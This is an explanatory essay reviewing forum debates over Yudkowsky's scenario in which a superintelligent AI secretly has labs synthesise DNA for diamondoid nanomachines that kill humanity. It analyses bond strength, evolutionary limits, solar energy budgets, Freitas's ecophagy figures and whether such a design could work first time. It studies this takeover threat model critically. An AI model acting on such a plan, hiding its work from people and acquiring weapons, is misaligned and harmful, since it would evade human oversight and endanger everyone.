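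Yudkowsky asked anyone who rejected his static-cling explanation why flesh isn't as strong as diamond. Pilgrim's answer, for horn, was that its keratin has far fewer cross-links than diamond. Sulfur hardens latex into rubber by adding links of the same kind. titotal responded by asking why silicon is weaker than diamond. Silicon crystals have the same structure as diamond and only covalent bonds, but those bonds are weaker. So a material can be much weaker than diamond even if static cling plays no part in holding it together.

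Yudkowsky said that lignin makes wood strong. In a December reply, bhauth pointed out that the strength comes from cellulose fibres, which lignin surrounds. Weak forces pass much of the load from fibre to fibre, but the fibres touch over such a large area that these forces are sufficient, as they are in carbon fibre set in epoxy. Lignin's units are joined by covalent bonds, so Yudkowsky agreed that his phrase "biology sticks to ionic bonds and static cling" was badly put and promised to "retire that one".

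Yudkowsky himself saw that bone was a problem for his static-cling argument, and called it his main qualm. He wrote that each ionic bond in bone mineral is as strong as a carbon bond in diamond, so weak bonds could not explain why bone is weaker than diamond. He attributed the difference mainly to irregularities and fault lines. But he also wrote that bone is stronger than wood because of its ionic bonds, which bhauth called a non sequitur. Bone resists crushing better than wood does, but many woods are harder to pull apart. The force needed to break a bond also depends on how steeply its energy rises as it stretches, which cannot be worked out from the bond's total energy.

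His explanation therefore works for the shape of a folded protein but not for most of the materials people think of as strong or weak.

### Hard, strong and tough

Part of the confusion came from the word "strong", which can refer to several properties. Hardness is resistance to scratching and denting. Tensile strength is the pull per unit of area that a material can withstand before it breaks. Fracture toughness is how well a material keeps an existing crack from spreading. Diamond is extremely hard, but an ordinary hammer can shatter it because its fracture toughness is low.

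One LessWrong commenter looked up the toughness figures, measured in megapascals times the square root of a metre. Common natural diamond is about 2. Bone is 2 to 4, and as much as 20 in places, because tiny cracks in it deflect the main crack. Another commenter, evidently Yudkowsky, had not expected a diamond rod to break before a bone one under a sudden blow, and said that this would change which metaphors he considered valid. However, researchers have made a less brittle diamond, with a much finer internal structure and a toughness of over 26.

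bhauth thought Yudkowsky was also confusing the strength of molecules with the strength of objects. Diamond films a quarter of a millimetre thick broke at between 230 and 410 megapascals. Weight for weight, that is worse than good timber, which can take about 100 megapascals along the grain and has about a sixth of diamond's density.

This comparison does not carry over to a machine the size of a bacterium. A brittle material breaks at its worst flaw, at a stress of roughly

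σ = K / √(πa)

where K is the fracture toughness and a is the depth of the flaw. With a toughness of 2, bhauth's films must have had flaws between 8 and 24 micrometres deep, and if the films were tougher, the flaws were deeper still. A typical bacterium is only one or two micrometres long, so flaws like these would not fit inside it. If the worst flaw were 10 nanometres deep, the same formula gives a breaking stress of about 11,000 megapascals. bhauth's correction is right for anything you could hold in your hand, but very small diamond parts could be far stronger than large ones.

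Covalent bonds also line up along the thread in spider silk, which bhauth noted can be stronger than steel of the same thickness. A physicist in the LessWrong thread expected the best possible carbon composite to be stronger than bone, tooth and silk, but by less than a factor of ten. That would be a real advantage, but much smaller than the hundredfold gap between covalent bonds and static cling.

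It is not clear how much even that would help a machine kill a cell. Yudkowsky was right about human cell membranes, which consist mainly of fatty molecules held together by the hydrophobic effect. But that means ordinary proteins can easily break them. Some bacteria already release toxins that assemble into pores and puncture the membrane. David Denkenberger made a similar point about larger attackers, noting that small parasites can already get through flesh.

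Yudkowsky was wrong to add that static cling holds bacterial cells together too. Most bacteria have a wall around the membrane, a covalently bonded net of sugar chains and short strings of amino acids. Penicillin stops growing bacteria from cross-linking this net, so they burst. A hard shell might help more in defence. White blood cells cannot digest asbestos fibres, and they might not be able to digest diamond either.

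### Whether titotal had been unfair

On 9 December, titotal (2023), in *titotal's Quick takes*, complained that readers had downvoted the article and had at one point voted a commenter with relevant expertise down to −16 just for agreeing with it. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that the article was inaccurate and had "strawmanned people extensively". titotal was offended, and Habryka then went through the article quotation by quotation.

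Habryka mainly argued that "held together" means different things at different levels. Covalent bonds hold a single protein together, while weaker forces hold different proteins to one another, so someone can truthfully say that proteins are held together by either. He found it absurd to suppose that Yudkowsky knew about van der Waals forces but not about the covalent bonds inside proteins. titotal replied that a speaker who doesn't mention a level is talking about the whole thing. As an example of an obviously bad sentence, titotal had offered the claim that flesh "instead of skeletons" holds animal bodies together. Habryka thought the claim was true, because bones without flesh fall in a heap. titotal answered that flesh without bones would fall too.

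Habryka was probably right about what Yudkowsky knew, and titotal came to accept that Yudkowsky had not meant to say anything false. But Habryka's defence did not quite match what Yudkowsky had said. Yudkowsky had compared proteins to folded spaghetti, which describes the folds within one protein rather than the contact between several. Habryka also said that the article had not mentioned covalent bonds in tertiary structure, although it had described disulfide links as pins that lock the folds in place. His example of such bonds was lignin, which is not a protein.

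titotal had gone too far in predicting how experts would react. A computational protein engineer, apparently the EA Forum user eca, called the spaghetti comparison "obviously incorrect as a matter of fact" but thought it a good analogy. eca had taken Yudkowsky to mean a protein-like molecule in which covalent bonds determine everything important about its structure and function. Such a molecule should work over a wider range of temperatures and in more kinds of liquid. titotal agreed that the line about experts was an overstatement and promised to change it.

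The engineer's version is a better argument than Yudkowsky's because it is about surviving heat and solvents rather than cutting flesh. Some plants make something close to what the engineer describes, small proteins called cyclotides, which survive boiling. A cyclotide's chain closes into a ring with three disulfide links across it. Cells can evidently use more covalent bonds when they are useful, so most other proteins are not weakly bonded simply because evolution never found an alternative.

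Yudkowsky had been speaking to the public, not to protein engineers. One reader who identified with that audience said they "definitely thought he meant" the literal version. That is only one person, but such a listener could not have corrected the statement unaided. Yudkowsky doubted that titotal could write an accurate version for a general audience. titotal responded with a two-sentence version that contrasted folded chains, held in place by various forces, with dense crystals that have only covalent bonds "and no weak links". This was slightly wrong, because diamond splits easily along certain planes, but it shows that Yudkowsky could have avoided the false statements without explaining the chemistry at length.

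### What evolution could not reach

Yudkowsky argued that tougher molecular machines had not evolved because natural selection proceeds by small mutations, each of which has to be useful when it appears, whereas an engineer can change several parts at once. He gave the example of a freely rotating wheel, which is useless without a bearing, and vice versa. He knew of only three that had evolved, including ATP synthase (the rotating enzyme that makes most of a cell's ATP) and the motor that turns a bacterium's tail.

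He thought strong bonds made the problem worse. A small change to a loosely folded protein often gives another protein that works, but a small change to a tightly bonded design rarely gives another working design. He suggested that making diamond might require three mutations at once, and that the first speck of diamond would probably not appear where it was needed.

bhauth thought this underrated evolution. Large animals lack wheels because blood vessels cannot keep turning, so nothing could feed a growing wheel, and because rolling is no better than walking without smooth ground. Neither problem exists inside a cell, and bhauth listed rotating machinery that unwinds DNA, copies it into RNA, repairs it or moves it across membranes. Back-and-forth motion is usually simpler and does the job, so cells use rotation only where it helps. Several items on the list merely turn as they follow the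 twist of the DNA, and are not wheels on an axle in Yudkowsky's sense. Still, his two best examples show that evolution can get past the very obstacle he described, even if it rarely does.

The two also disagreed about diamond bones. Yudkowsky saw little benefit in stronger bone if the muscle tears first. bhauth replied that a stronger material would let an animal have lighter bones. But bone mineral forms from ions dissolved in water, which the body can carry to where it needs them, and diamond has no such ingredients. On this view, chemistry kept animals from evolving diamond bones, and more mutations would not have helped.

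A reader asked why enzymes couldn't build diamond, since they routinely join carbon atoms to make fats. bhauth explained that most such reactions depend on nearby groups of atoms, and often on a temporary double bond. A carbon atom inside diamond has four carbon neighbours. When the fourth is attached, the other three bonds are already fixed and leave no room for a double bond, so the reaction needs a much more energetic intermediate. The reader accepted this and added that the diamond itself would block more than half the space around the atom, which the enzyme would need to carry out the reaction. The reader still thought a few routes were possible, though all of them had problems.

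Enzymes can attach a fourth carbon in easier circumstances. Cholesterol contains two carbon atoms that are each bonded to four other carbons, and the enzyme that builds its ring system works through highly reactive, positively charged intermediates. But that enzyme starts with a flexible chain containing several double bonds, which it can fold into position before the reaction begins. A finished diamond surface has neither the flexibility nor the double bonds. bhauth's case against diamond-making enzymes is therefore strong, although making diamond with enzymes is better described as very hard than as impossible.

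*grey goo is unlikely* gives a general rule that a new idea for something cells could do is often impossible, useless or already in use somewhere. bhauth allowed exceptions, such as repairing harmful mutations and the arms race between pathogens and their hosts. bhauth's own pathway for capturing carbon dioxide would be another exception if it works as described, because it would improve one of the most important processes on Earth in a way that evolution has not.

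titotal took a position between the two. Evolution works under constraints, so a designer without them should be able to do better, "almost by definition". But life has had more than three billion years of testing across the whole planet. titotal thought that anyone who wanted better molecular machines quickly, human or AI, should build on what cells already do instead of starting again.

One LessWrong commenter suggested a clearer example of something evolution could not produce. Viruses depend on their host reading genes in the standard way, so a microbe with a different genetic code would be immune to all existing viruses. A series of small mutations could not produce such a microbe, because changing the code spoils thousands of genes at once. Biologists have already made part of this change by rewriting the genome of *E. coli*, and some of the resulting strains resist many viruses.

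Randall's example of mirror life is similar. A cell with one reversed part among thousands of normal ones would generally be worse off, so Yudkowsky's argument about small steps can explain why evolution missed mirror life. This does not show that evolution also missed something stronger, because a mirror protein has the same bonds as the ordinary one, with the same energies, and unfolds at the same temperature in plain water.

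bhauth was not very worried about mirror life and saw no scientific reason for the sudden concern, but considered artificial pathogens in general a major danger and saw no real benefit in making mirror organisms. If immune systems did struggle to deal with them, they could be dangerous without being any tougher than ordinary bacteria.

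## Whether sunlight and air could feed such machines

Yudkowsky's machines would copy themselves using sunlight and the carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen in the air. Drexler's grey goo warning, which Freitas and Merkle quote in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), also covered artificial "plants" that could crowd out real ones with leaves no more efficient than the solar cells of the day. Real plants already live on light and air, so it can be done. People disputed whether machines made of diamond could do it fast enough to matter, assuming they could build diamond at ordinary temperatures at all.

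Making diamond from air takes a lot of energy. Burning carbon produces carbon dioxide and releases energy, so a machine that turns carbon dioxide back into diamond must supply at least as much energy as burning the diamond would release. This is about 395 kilojoules per mole (12 grams) of carbon.

### The forum's estimates

Commenting on titotal's September 2023 investigation, Mikola Lysenko tried to work out whether the sun could supply that much energy. Lysenko assumed about 10²⁰ moles of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, 390 kilojoules per mole and 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight. Lysenko concluded that turning even 1% of the atmosphere into diamond machines would take thousands of years, which would rule out most grey goo scenarios, but called the model "probably quite stupid" and hoped someone had a better one.

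The arithmetic is wrong even with those inputs. Multiplying 10²⁰ moles by 390 kilojoules gives 3.9 × 10²⁵ joules, which 10¹⁷ watts delivers in about 12 years. At that rate, 1% of the atmosphere would take six or seven weeks. In one of three replies on the LessWrong page *All of Mikola Lysenko's Comments + Replies*, avturchin rounded the energy up to 10²⁶ joules and got 30 years for the whole atmosphere, but still agreed that a quick solar-powered apocalypse was unfeasible. By that estimate, 1% would take less than four months.

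Neither of them noticed a bigger mistake. The atmosphere contains about 1.8 × 10²⁰ moles of gas, nearly all of it nitrogen and oxygen. Only about 7.6 × 10¹⁶ moles are carbon dioxide. Turning all the carbon dioxide into diamond would take 3 × 10²² joules, or three and a half days of sunlight at perfect efficiency and about a year at 1% efficiency.

Another reply, from PeterMcCluskey, pointed to a more careful analysis by Freitas (2000), *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, which covers how fast self-copying machines could spread and what would slow them down. One of his figures is a simple check on Lysenko's estimate. Living things fix about 120 billion tonnes of carbon a year, more than a tenth of the carbon in the air, so they already take up 1% of it in about a month.

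### How long one copy takes

A machine can use only the light that falls on it, so its copying speed depends on its size. For a solid cube,

t = uL / (εI)

where L is the length of a side, u is the energy stored in each cubic metre of diamond (1.2 × 10¹¹ joules), I is the intensity of the light and ε is the fraction of the light's energy that ends up in the copy. A cube one micrometre wide, about the size of a small bacterium, stores 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ joules. Full sunlight on one face delivers 10⁻⁹ watts. The cube therefore needs about two minutes to collect enough energy for a copy at perfect efficiency, and just over three hours at 1%, which is roughly what a good crop plant manages.

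| What is copying | Conditions | Time per copy |
|---|---|---|
| One-micrometre diamond cube | Full sunlight, 100% efficiency | 2 minutes |
| One-micrometre diamond cube | Full sunlight, 1% efficiency | 3 hours |
| One-micrometre diamond cube | Average sunlight including nights and clouds, 1% efficiency | 16 hours |
| *E. coli* | Plentiful food | 20 minutes |
| Fastest known cyanobacteria | Bright light, extra carbon dioxide | About 2 hours |
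| Ordinary algae | Good conditions | 1 to 2 days |

Comparing the machines with *E. coli* is unfair because *E. coli* eats molecules that other organisms have already made. Algae and cyanobacteria build themselves from carbon dioxide and light, as the machines would. The cube does about as well as they do, even though it stores about seventeen times as much energy as a bacterium of the same size, which is mostly water. Lysenko correctly suspected that hijacking living material would take less energy than building everything from scratch.

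The calculation leaves several things out. Pure diamond is transparent, so the machine would need something else to absorb light, and even then an object this small would let much of the light through. It would also have to extract carbon dioxide from air, which contains very little of it. bhauth argued that binding such molecules strongly at every step would take too much energy to compete with biology. In theory, concentrating the gas would take at least about 19 kilojoules per mole, only 5% of the energy needed to make the diamond, though a real machine would use more. A single machine would not overheat, because air would carry away enough waste heat to keep the cube within a hundredth of a degree of its surroundings.

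For machines that live on air, which he called "aerovores", Freitas calculated how long it would take to collect both the atoms and the energy needed to make a copy. Lysenko read the paper and wrongly complained that he had based his copying times on atoms, not energy. Freitas's example was an inefficient sphere two micrometres across, which would use 100 megajoules for each kilogram it built, although diamond needs only 33. If it turned 10% of the light it caught into useful energy, it would take between 3 and 15 hours to copy itself. He calculated that collecting enough carbon would take 12,300 seconds, or about three and a half hours, and concluded that carbon was the main limit.

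That second figure seems to be a slip. Freitas assumed that binding sites cover a tenth of the machine's surface and catch one in every hundred carbon dioxide molecules that hit them. With the values he lists, his formula gives about 12 seconds, so his figure is off by a factor of a thousand, as if he had entered the volume of a mole of gas in litres instead of cubic metres. The corrected figure supports Lysenko's guess that energy would limit the machines more than materials would. It doesn't change the copying time much, because the machine still needs hours to collect enough sunlight.

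### When the machines shade one another

Smaller machines copy faster, but ultraviolet light limits how small they can be. Freitas assumed that a single broken bond would disable a machine. To survive long enough to make 64 copies, the smallest workable core would need a graphite shield that took up 99% of the machine's volume and made the whole sphere 550 nanometres across. The shielded machine could still copy itself in about 46 minutes.

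Yudkowsky knew this analysis well. Freitas thanked him for comments on a draft, and in May 2000, 22 years before the list of lethalities, Yudkowsky discussed the published paper on an email list. He objected that engineers would have to design such machines to tolerate errors anyway, so Freitas should have allowed for 1,000 or even 10,000 broken bonds. He was right, but with 10,000 broken bonds the same formula gives a sphere about 340 nanometres across, which would copy itself only roughly 40% faster.

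Exponential growth would end once the machines blocked most of the sunlight, because after that each new machine would take light from another. Freitas calculated that machines multiplying from a single one would reach this point in two days if nothing slowed their spread, using only about 0.2% of the carbon in the air. They would then need another 72 days to use up the rest. But machines drifting on ordinary winds at 10 metres a second would take about a month to spread worldwide from a single site, so the sky could not go dark in two days unless someone released machines at many sites. The jet streams that Yudkowsky mentions blow several times faster, but Freitas left them out.

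He found this reassuring because people would see it coming. Instruments could already detect a 1% drop in sunlight, and sensitive dust monitors might detect the machines much earlier, but only three and a half hours would pass between a 1% drop and full darkness. As a defence, he proposed sending up 88 kilograms of nanorobots from each of a million sites to drag a net of carbon nanotubes down through the whole atmosphere in a day. That plan needs defenders whose nanotechnology is as good as the attackers', but in Yudkowsky's scenario only the AI has nanotechnology.

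The machines also would not have to darken the sky to kill people. MichaelStJules asked Lysenko whether 1% of the atmosphere was far more than the machines would need, and it was. Freitas estimated that machines could kill a person in one second just by drilling through tissue if they made up 0.06% of the body, or about 42 grams. For eight billion people, that is about 340,000 tonnes of machines. Building them would take less energy than the sunlight that reaches Earth in one second, and they would dim the sky by about 0.1% at most. A cube that copied itself every 16 hours could reach that total in about seven weeks.

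Getting the machines into people would be harder. If 340,000 tonnes of them were spread evenly through the air, each person would breathe in about a millionth of a gram a day. To kill everyone in the same second, they would have to seek people out, carry a poison that works in tiny amounts, or multiply inside the body. Almost no sunlight reaches the inside of the body, so machines multiplying there would need another source of energy, which Yudkowsky's description doesn't mention.

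### Heat, and machines that eat living things

One LessWrong commenter asked why the machines would use carbon dioxide when wood, plastic and fossil fuels contain far more usable energy. Someone answered that Yudkowsky probably chose air so that the machines could spread more freely. Most of Freitas's paper is about machines that eat living things instead, and his best-known result applies only to those. They release heat as they feed. If they used 100 megajoules per kilogram and worked slowly enough to warm the Earth by only about 4 °C, they would need around 20 months to consume the biosphere. If they worked faster, satellites would detect the heat sooner.

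In *Freitas on Gray Goo* (2000), the cryptographer Hal Finney objected that people would notice the loss of New York well before the temperature rose by four degrees. He added that the time required depends directly on how much energy the machines waste. Plants use only 38 megajoules per kilogram of carbon. At 10 megajoules per kilogram, another of Freitas's scenarios would shrink from seven months to about three weeks. Robert Bradbury, who had reviewed Freitas's paper, replied that he knew of no evidence that a machine could be both efficient and fast, and that early nanotechnology would surely be less efficient than biology. Yudkowsky sided with Finney.

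The argument about waste heat has little bearing on the diamondoid bacteria. Sunlight warms the Earth whether or not a machine uses it first, so solar-powered machines would not be detectable by their waste heat. They could, however, change how much sunlight the Earth absorbs by darkening the sky.

Lysenko also cited Freitas's remark that diamond stores more energy than the living material the machines would eat. Freitas thought the machines might therefore be unable to turn all of the material's carbon into diamond. Diamond does store several times more energy per unit volume, but only because its carbon is packed so tightly. Burning sugar releases about 467 kilojoules per mole of carbon, while burning diamond releases about 395, so turning sugar into diamond and water would release energy overall. A machine as inefficient as the ones Freitas had in mind would still have to burn most of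 its food for power.

### Elements the air does not supply

Carbon dioxide, water vapour, nitrogen and oxygen in the air could supply carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen (CHON), but the published designs for diamondoid machinery also use other elements. Freitas examined designs for three parts. CHON made up 91% of a fine-positioning device, but only 37% of a gas pump and 30% of a gear. More than half of the pump and the gear was silicon, which is present in air only as dust. He thought making a machine almost entirely of CHON would be "very difficult" but possible in theory.

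bhauth made a similar point about metals. Algae and bacteria often run short of iron, which many enzymes need to work, and anything made mostly of iron would grow far more slowly still. DaemonicSigil agreed that rare materials were a real constraint but did not expect anyone to build nanobots mainly out of iron.

Getting small amounts of metal could be a problem too. At the dust level Freitas used for ordinary air, if the grains were a micrometre wide, a machine of about the same size would typically drift for years before hitting one. It could find plenty of iron by landing on soil, but it would have to digest rock and would no longer be living on air.

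Living things use metals for the jobs these machines would have to do. Plants split water with a cluster of manganese and calcium atoms, and the bacteria that capture nitrogen from the air use iron, usually with molybdenum. The tool tips designed for placing carbon on diamond also contain germanium, silicon or tin. Chemists have reported splitting water in sunlight with carbon nitride, which contains no metal, so some of this chemistry may be possible with CHON alone. But nobody has shown how to make diamond that way, let alone the tools that would make it. The energy supply would limit the machines to growing roughly as fast as algae, which is fast enough for the scenario, so the missing chemistry is a much stronger reason to doubt the scenario than any shortage of sunlight or carbon.

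## How quickly a superintelligent AI could develop them

Nobody in 2023 knew how to turn air into diamond machinery, but a problem that has defeated people might not defeat something far cleverer for long. The participants argued about this at length and often talked past one another, because they had four different questions in mind:

1. Do the laws of physics allow such a machine?
2. Could any civilization build one, given as much time as it liked?
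3. Could superintelligent AIs build one within a few years?
4. Could an AI build one in secret, with a design that works the first time?

Yudkowsky's scenario, in which an AI emails DNA sequences to companies that don't know what they are for, needs a yes to all four.

### Sixty years at the 2023 pace

titotal guessed that Drexler-style nanofactories were at least 60 years away at the rate of research in 2023, if anyone could build them at all. No calculation lies behind the figure. titotal compared the technology with fusion power, which people had been calling 20 years away for more than three decades. Fusion at least had proofs of concept, and nanofactories looked about 20 years short even of that stage. After placing one pair of carbon atoms, researchers would have to place the next, build something complicated without getting the tool stuck, and then give the machine raw materials, power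 and a way to move.

The advocates' forecasts had been much too early. In 1999 Yudkowsky wrote that in 1995 Drexler had been giving 2015 as a rough date, and that his own guess was 2010 at the latest. Kokotajlo agreed that Drexler and "young Yudkowsky" had probably been wrong to expect ordinary human science to develop the technology within their lifetimes.

The Ottawa team's work on silicon showed less than three years later that pessimistic judgements can go out of date too. titotal had remarked that the diamond project might have produced something useful to experimenters if there had been time to study silicon as well. The Ottawa company had published none of these results in 2023, so no outsider could have counted them in the "current rate of research". This early step shows that published papers are a poor guide to how fast such a small field is moving, though it doesn't refute a 60-year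 estimate.

titotal also considered whether AI would speed things up, but only over the next decade or so, and on the assumption that no intelligence explosion occurs. On that assumption the gains looked modest. Faster software would let a project test more materials, and machine learning might help to sharpen a microscope's tip or position atoms. But while a program can play a hundred thousand games of Go in a minute, a good quantum simulation can occupy a supercomputer for days or weeks. In the laboratory, people have to order parts, prepare samples, maintain equipment and work out why the last experiment failed. No AI, titotal wrote, could yet discover that "your idiot labmate Bob" had been contaminating the samples.

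One LessWrong commenter liked titotal's account of nanotechnology but called it mostly a non sequitur as a reply to Yudkowsky, because it concerned what human researchers could do soon. titotal answered that the physical difficulties were plainly relevant, and they are, since a superintelligence would have to work with the same difficult surfaces. But the 60-year figure isn't relevant, because it assumes there is no superintelligence.

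### A million superintelligences

Kokotajlo made much the same complaint in the comments on titotal's post. He wanted to know whether a million superintelligences could develop the technology in a few years or less. He thought that if they needed ten years, they would probably find a better way to take over first.

He first imagined a galactic empire of superintelligences working for a million years. He wrote that they could of course build the machine if physics allows it, and titotal called that almost certain. Both men's answers, all guesses, were as follows.

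| Claim | Kokotajlo | titotal |
|---|---|---|
| Physics allows a self-copying nanofactory made of diamondoid | About 80% | 0 to 10% |
| Physics allows something similar in some material | 95% | Above 95% |
| A galactic empire could build it in a million years, if physics allows it | "Of course" | Almost certain |
| A million superintelligences could build one in a few years | About 50% | Probably not (no figure) |
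| Some very powerful nanofactory will actually appear | About 50% | No figure |
| It will consist of diamondoid | About 5% | No figure |

Kokotajlo's 5% could mean the chance of ever seeing a diamondoid nanofactory, or the share of nanofactories that would be diamondoid.

titotal's low figure for diamondoid rested on the number of steps. If even one proves unworkable, the whole process fails, and the simulations had already turned up tips that stick together or steal hydrogen. This is a good reason to doubt any particular design. It is a weak reason to think that no design exists, because those faults belong to one family of tool tips and a galactic empire could try others.

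For the shorter deadline, Kokotajlo spread his guesses about how much insight, computing and experiment the job requires over many orders of magnitude, because nobody knows. He reasoned that a million superintelligences could do many orders of magnitude more research than humanity has done so far, and that this might well be enough.

A made-up example shows the appeal of this argument and its weak point. Suppose the job needs between one and a trillion times as much work as people have done, with every power of ten equally likely. AIs that can do a million times as much work as people have done would then have an even chance of finishing it. But if the missing work consists of experiments, and the AIs can run only a hundred times as many as people have, their chance falls to about one in six. Kokotajlo expected insight to be easy to get and was unsure whether experimental data or computing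 power would run short. titotal expected experiments to run short.

titotal described the AI's position as a dilemma. If it relies on people in a laboratory, it goes at their pace and won't finish in a few years. If it wants to do without them, it has to build an automated laboratory, which also takes people and probably more than a few years. Kokotajlo replied that the people would serve only as hands, so the work need not go at a human pace, and that superintelligences with an obedient nation at their disposal might build an automated laboratory in less than a year, and in a few years at most.

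The history of the experiments partly supports each of them. Moriarty's team lost months to repairing tips and preparing diamond, and better advice would not have made a tip travel to the repair sample and back any faster. But the Ottawa team later found a way to avoid repairing tips at all. A good enough idea can remove a slow step, and Kokotajlo's AIs would have many ideas.

They also disagreed about whether such AIs would exist. Kokotajlo thought there would probably be a million superintelligences by 2030, since anyone able to run one would have enough computers to run many copies. titotal called this "a very wild claim" and cited AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra's estimate of a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036, which she had already raised to about 35% in August 2022. titotal also expected that some of the superintelligences would betray the others to humanity in return for favours,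 and that someone in the obedient nation would talk.

Kokotajlo then asked whether titotal accepted that a million cooperating superintelligences, with a nation's help, could make impressive self-copying nanotechnology in a few years. If so, they could stop discussing chemistry and argue about whether that situation would arise. titotal did not reply in that thread.

### What a computer can work out

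An AI could avoid slow laboratory experiments if it could calculate what the atoms will do. Schrödinger's equation describes how electrons behave and therefore how atoms bond, but solving it exactly is infeasible for all but the smallest systems.

One sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the smallest unit of table salt, have 28 electrons between them. On a coarse grid of ten points in each direction, each electron has 1,000 possible places. Because electrons repel one another, an exact description needs a number for every combination of places, not just a record of where each electron tends to be. That takes 1,000²⁸, or 10⁸⁴, numbers, which is more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Each additional electron multiplies the total by 1,000.

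Density functional theory, the method behind the diamond simulations, gets around this problem by tracking only the density of electrons at each point in space. On the same grid, that takes 1,000 numbers however many electrons there are. But one term in the energy, which covers the subtler ways electrons avoid one another, has no known exact formula that anyone can use. Researchers substitute one of hundreds of approximations, called functionals.

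Even then, the computing time rises roughly with the cube of the number of electrons. If a calculation on 100 electrons takes a minute, one on 1,000 takes about 17 hours and one on 10,000 takes nearly two years. With more accurate methods, the time rises even faster. Each calculation also covers only a single arrangement of the atoms. To follow the atoms as they move, a simulation has to repeat the calculation for about every femtosecond (a millionth of a billionth of a second) of motion, so simulating a thousandth of a second would take a trillion repeats.

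titotal's favourite illustration of the errors was the band gap, a property that determines, among other things, the colour of an LED. In titotal, in *AI is not taking over material science (for now)*, a later report on a conference in the field, even the best methods can miss it by 10% or more. That is a fair warning about computational physics, but the designer of a tool tip cares more about the energies of bonds, which the same methods usually predict better.

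A more pessimistic LessWrong commenter, who ran a molecular nanotechnology company, wrote that simulating these reactions properly takes a method whose computing time rises with the seventh power of the system's size, and that helium is the biggest thing anyone could simulate that way. Faster methods often have errors larger than the energy differences that matter, and their precise predictions for building diamond had not worked as expected in the laboratory.

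The remark about helium is wrong. Chemists routinely apply coupled cluster, a method whose computing time grows with the seventh power of the system's size, to molecules of a dozen atoms or more. The complaint about errors is more serious, but how much they matter depends on the question. In the 2004 study of diamond tool tips, leaving the carbon pair behind with a germanium tip took 64 kilojoules per mole more energy than taking it back. A good functional is usually accurate to about 10 kilojoules per mole, so it should at least predict correctly which outcome takes less energy. Reaction rates are much more sensitive, because an error of 10 kilojoules per mole in the height of an energy barrier changes the predicted rate at room temperature more than fiftyfold.

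A commenter on *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligance* pointed out that a designer needs computationally demanding calculations only for the basic parts. Engineers, for example, simulate the flow of charge in a single transistor, then treat it as a simple component when they design a circuit. The owner of the nanotechnology company partly agreed, since large, rigid, slow-moving parts are easy to simulate with less demanding methods. So the difficulty lies mainly in the reactions that make the parts, and much less in designing machines from those parts.

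### Whether protein folding is a fair comparison

In reply to dankrad, a commenter who was evidently Yudkowsky said he was told in 2008 that even a superintelligence could not solve the protein folding problem. He had considered it the hardest step toward nanotechnology, and had claimed only that an AI could solve it for proteins specially chosen to fold predictably. Then AlphaFold 2, which was nowhere near superintelligent, predicted the shapes of natural proteins in general. He thought dankrad's way of reasoning would have ruled that out.

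AlphaFold 2 does show that a problem can look intractable and still have a good approximate solution. It learned patterns from known proteins and used them to predict structures almost directly, without simulating each femtosecond of folding. Mathematicians had proved that simplified versions of the folding problem are extremely hard in the worst case, but natural proteins are not worst cases, because evolution has favoured chains that fold reliably.

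It learned those patterns from about 170,000 structures that experimenters had spent decades measuring. The owner of the nanotechnology company stressed that mechanosynthesis has no comparable dataset. A learning system could train on simulated reactions instead, but nobody could tell whether it had learned chemistry or the simulations' errors. The best data now available, from the Ottawa experiments, cover only a few hundred attempts to place carbon on one kind of surface.

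dankrad added that proteins are unusually convenient, since cells make all of them from the same small set of building blocks, and that knowing a protein's shape does not tell you what it will do. Another commenter said that AlphaFold 2 was unreliable on long loops and that prediction was nowhere near handling proteins that interact. The second half of that has aged badly. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, predicts how proteins fit together with one another, with DNA and with many small molecules, though it too makes mistakes.

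The comparison therefore gets weaker as Yudkowsky's scenario progresses. The AI starts by designing proteins and can draw on all that data, but the machinery must later make something unlike a protein, for which there is no archive of past results.

### Getting it right the first time

Even if a million superintelligences could do the job with enough laboratories, an AI trying to hide might get very few attempts. dankrad considered several ways an AI might avoid the need for experiments. An experienced engineer can design a complicated circuit board that works the first time, but only because manufacturers have already tested every chip on it, and nanomachines have no catalogue of tested parts. An AI could start from living cells, which already copy themselves, but it would then have to make them communicate and run software, which dankrad called a monumental task. It also couldn't hide its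 tests inside unrelated research, because most of what it needs to learn is specific to nanomachines.

dankrad did not think that many simultaneous attempts would help either. Even 10,000 at once would fail, because the necessary facts are not in the existing data, just as no amount of everyday measurement can replace a particle accelerator.

The most persistent critic in that thread answered with passages from Drexler's 2013 book *Radical Abundance*. Drexler argued that engineers don't need to understand everything, because they can avoid unknowns or allow for them. For example, a tap works even though nobody can predict the swirls in the turbulent water in its pipe. dankrad agreed that engineers do this, but replied that finding such dependable designs first takes a lot of experimenting. If forced to choose, the critic leaned towards a superintelligence succeeding without experiments, but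 would not have bet either way at even odds.

The same critic suggested that a plan could have experiments built into it, so that only the first stage would need to work straight away. This is a better reply, because crude machines that can test and adjust their own products would not need a finished design for the later stages. But they would need some way to observe the results. In Yudkowsky's 2008 version, the first-stage system might take instructions from a loudspeaker attached to the beaker, but he did not describe how it would report back.

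titotal had gone through the 2022 scenario stage by stage, asking whether an AI could carry out each one in its first few tries with almost no experiments. Persuading a laboratory to help looked easy. Designing proteins that form a working nanofactory looked unlikely, and so did designing a weapon that works in every human body and coordinating it across the whole planet. titotal put the chance that at least one stage was beyond calculation at over 99%, but added that this did not make world domination impossible. An AI that has to experiment takes longer, makes mistakes and gives people chances to notice.

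Some of that estimate's requirements seem stricter than necessary. Poisoners have never needed an exact model of the human body, and a self-copying machine could miss many people on its first attempt and try again. The doubt about the first nanofactory is harder to answer, because every later step depends on having one.

A commenter on titotal's investigation asked whether 10,000 of the most brilliant human scientists and engineers could design working nanotechnology if they were immortal, had perfect memories, and thought for a billion years. They could do 10³⁰ computer operations in total, but effectively no interesting experiments. The commenter guessed that they had a 40% chance, and expected a superintelligence to be more capable still. The owner of the nanotechnology company answered "No, absolutely not", and said that even a billion years of thinking wouldn't let you work out how many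 fingers someone is holding behind their back.

A single good graphics card could perform about 10³⁰ operations in a billion years, but that total is enough for very roughly a hundred trillion density functional calculations on molecules of ordinary size. The scientists would run short of measurements long before they ran short of computation.

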